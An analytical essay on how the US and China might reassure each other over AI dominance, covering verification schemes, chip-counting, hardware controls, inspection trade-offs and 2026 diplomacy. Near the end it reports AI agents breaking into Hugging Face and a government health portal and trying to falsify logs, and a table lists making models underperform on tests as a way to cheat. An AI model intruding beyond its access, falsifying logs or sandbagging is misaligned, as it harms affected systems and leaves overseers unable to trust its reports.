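These mechanisms look so weak partly because the hardest case assumes a rival certain that the United States will gain the power to dominate. A real rival may doubt that dominance is possible, near or intended. In the worked example of preventive war, the declining state attacked only if it saw more than about a 26 per cent chance that all three were true.

If the rival is certain about the first two points, the United States has to convince it that the chance of American aggression is below 26 per cent. If the rival gives each of those points a 70 per cent chance, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent, and it will hold back as long as it puts the chance of aggression below about 53 per cent. A rival that initially put the chance of aggression at 70 per cent would then have to lower its estimate by 17 points instead of 44, and measures that could never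 provide a guarantee might be enough to achieve that.

The promise may not have to be permanent either. If China expects to catch up within a few years, it needs reassurance only until then. In the example of successive presidents, China could accept the risk over two presidencies.

But doubts about whether dominance is possible or near can disappear quickly, and attempts to reassure rivals might help to remove them. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes if those programmes use AI. Foreign officials might take the change as a sign that a decisive weapon is on the way. Patell and Guest think this risk is worth taking, because the new rules would be weak evidence of one.

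### Preventing the imbalance

States could also try to stop any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. They might keep AI capabilities balanced, agree not to develop superintelligence, or build limits into AI chips.

| Approach | What a rival verifies | What cheating looks like | How much warning it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping capabilities balanced | That neither side's best model is far ahead | Hiding a better model, or making a model do badly on tests | A few months at most, possibly none |
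| Not building superintelligence | That nobody is training or running AI above an agreed limit | A secret data centre, or forbidden work among ordinary commercial work | A year or more if it needs new buildings, little or none if better algorithms are enough |
| Limits in hardware | That chips run only permitted work | Tampering, using old chips, or secretly making chips without the controls | Almost immediate for detected tampering, none for chips that inspectors never find |

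A balance in AI capabilities would leave the declining state little reason to attack, and neither country would have to stop developing AI. But a violation would be hard to tell from an ordinary lead. AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models varied by about three months depending on the test, so a country could hide an extra month or two of progress.

The leading state would also have to share technology or slow down, but American policy is to stay ahead. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four days later that American companies needed to keep their lead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

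Katzke and Futerman argue for an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever it expected. They think states would prefer restraint because even a state that raced alone would risk a war, the loss of control over its own AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home.

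Their argument depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone, as some invented values show. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a race between them 4, racing alone 8, and holding back while the other races 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same, and inspections could provide that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 12, a state should race however much it trusts its rival. Leaders who believe they can control a superintelligence, and who do not expect an attack, may well value racing alone at closer to 12.

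Inspections could change that choice only if they caught cheating in time and led to a penalty for it. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. These are the conditions under which inspections have worked in the past. Their expectation is plausible for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but much less so for a company improving its ordinary products.

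Inspectors who count chips would have to account for nearly all of them. Pruet and colleagues estimated that there were five million American AI chips. If 2 per cent were missing, those 100,000 chips could produce a forbidden model in three months, assuming the model required that many chips for that long. If only 0.2 per cent were missing, the same work would take two and a half years, which would give spies a good chance of finding it. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would reduce the time to three months again.

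Hardware controls could make the counting easier. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant casing would check an AI chip's work against agreed rules. The rules might cap the size of a training run, and governments could update them by agreement. Aarne and Petrie also discuss using such chips to preserve a balance of power if one country would otherwise get far ahead.

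Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might still take several years to develop. The technology also wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use, so inspectors would first have to find those and modify or retire them. Each side would also have to trust the chip's design, since a maker that hid a flaw in it could evade the rules or shut down its rival's computers.

### Openness and secrecy

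Inspectors who learn enough to detect cheating may also learn enough to steal or destroy what they are inspecting. A rival could use a complete list of a country's data centres to choose targets. It could also use training records to build a better model, and test results to find attacks that the country's cyber defences would miss. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict between openness and security is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

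In one of their cases, American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi weapons sites and security services in December 1998. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on those security services. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it was also right to suspect that some of them were helping its enemy.

A government's best choice is often a middle level of inspection access. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, and that undetected cheating would do it 100 units of harm. It also expects some harm from giving the rival's inspectors the same access in return.

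| Access | Share of cheating detected | Expected loss from cheating | Cost of its own exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | 30% | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Counting chips on site | 70% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reading code and training records | 95% | 1 | 15 | 16 |

In this case, counting chips on site is the best option. But if the government feared an attack on its data centres and scored that exposure at 10, the total would rise to 16, and the government would do better to keep inspectors out. Inspections are therefore hardest to arrange between states that already fear preventive attack, even though those states need them most.

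Secure chips could ease the conflict if they reported whether a rule had been followed without revealing anything else about the model. They would still reveal roughly how many chips a country had. The leading state wants secrecy mainly to prevent theft, while the follower may want to hide how far behind it is.

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first session of the US-China dialogue on AI in New York in September 2026, as part of the two countries' trade talks (华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's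 preferred term, "super intelligence".

华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, republished from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described plans for the next session of the AI dialogue between China and the United States. The two sides were to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. They later set the session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the session took place.

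The dialogue and the channel give a foreign rival direct information, but mostly about accidents. In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says he expects such intrusions to be among the events that trigger a call. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

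If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, the United States would have to call China and show that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could do this. If China believed that 20 per cent of such intrusions were deliberate, a call alone would not change that estimate, because the United States would claim an accident either way. If the United States also sent technical records that a deliberate attacker could fake convincingly only one time in four, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate would fall to about 6 per cent. But the records might reveal how American systems work, and China might not trust them, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify its logs.

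Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which goes further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's own account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi but gave no details. A rival can learn very little from this agreement. A commander who approves a machine's whole plan in ten seconds would arguably satisfy it, and no foreign observer could tell.

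Officials from the two armed forces met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought talking could still build some confidence.

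The measures American companies have accepted are aimed mainly at a domestic audience. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It might reassure Americans that somebody is checking the companies, but it does not limit what the American government may do with their models.

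Outside evaluators would learn much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could notice a dangerous new ability months before the public did. A Chinese official would benefit only if the evaluators published their findings, and would still have to decide whether to believe Americans working inside an American company.

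Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, Chinese experts could better judge published American test results. The exchange would not help them assess models whose results stayed secret. An honest report that a new model could break into well-defended networks might also alarm them more than silence would.
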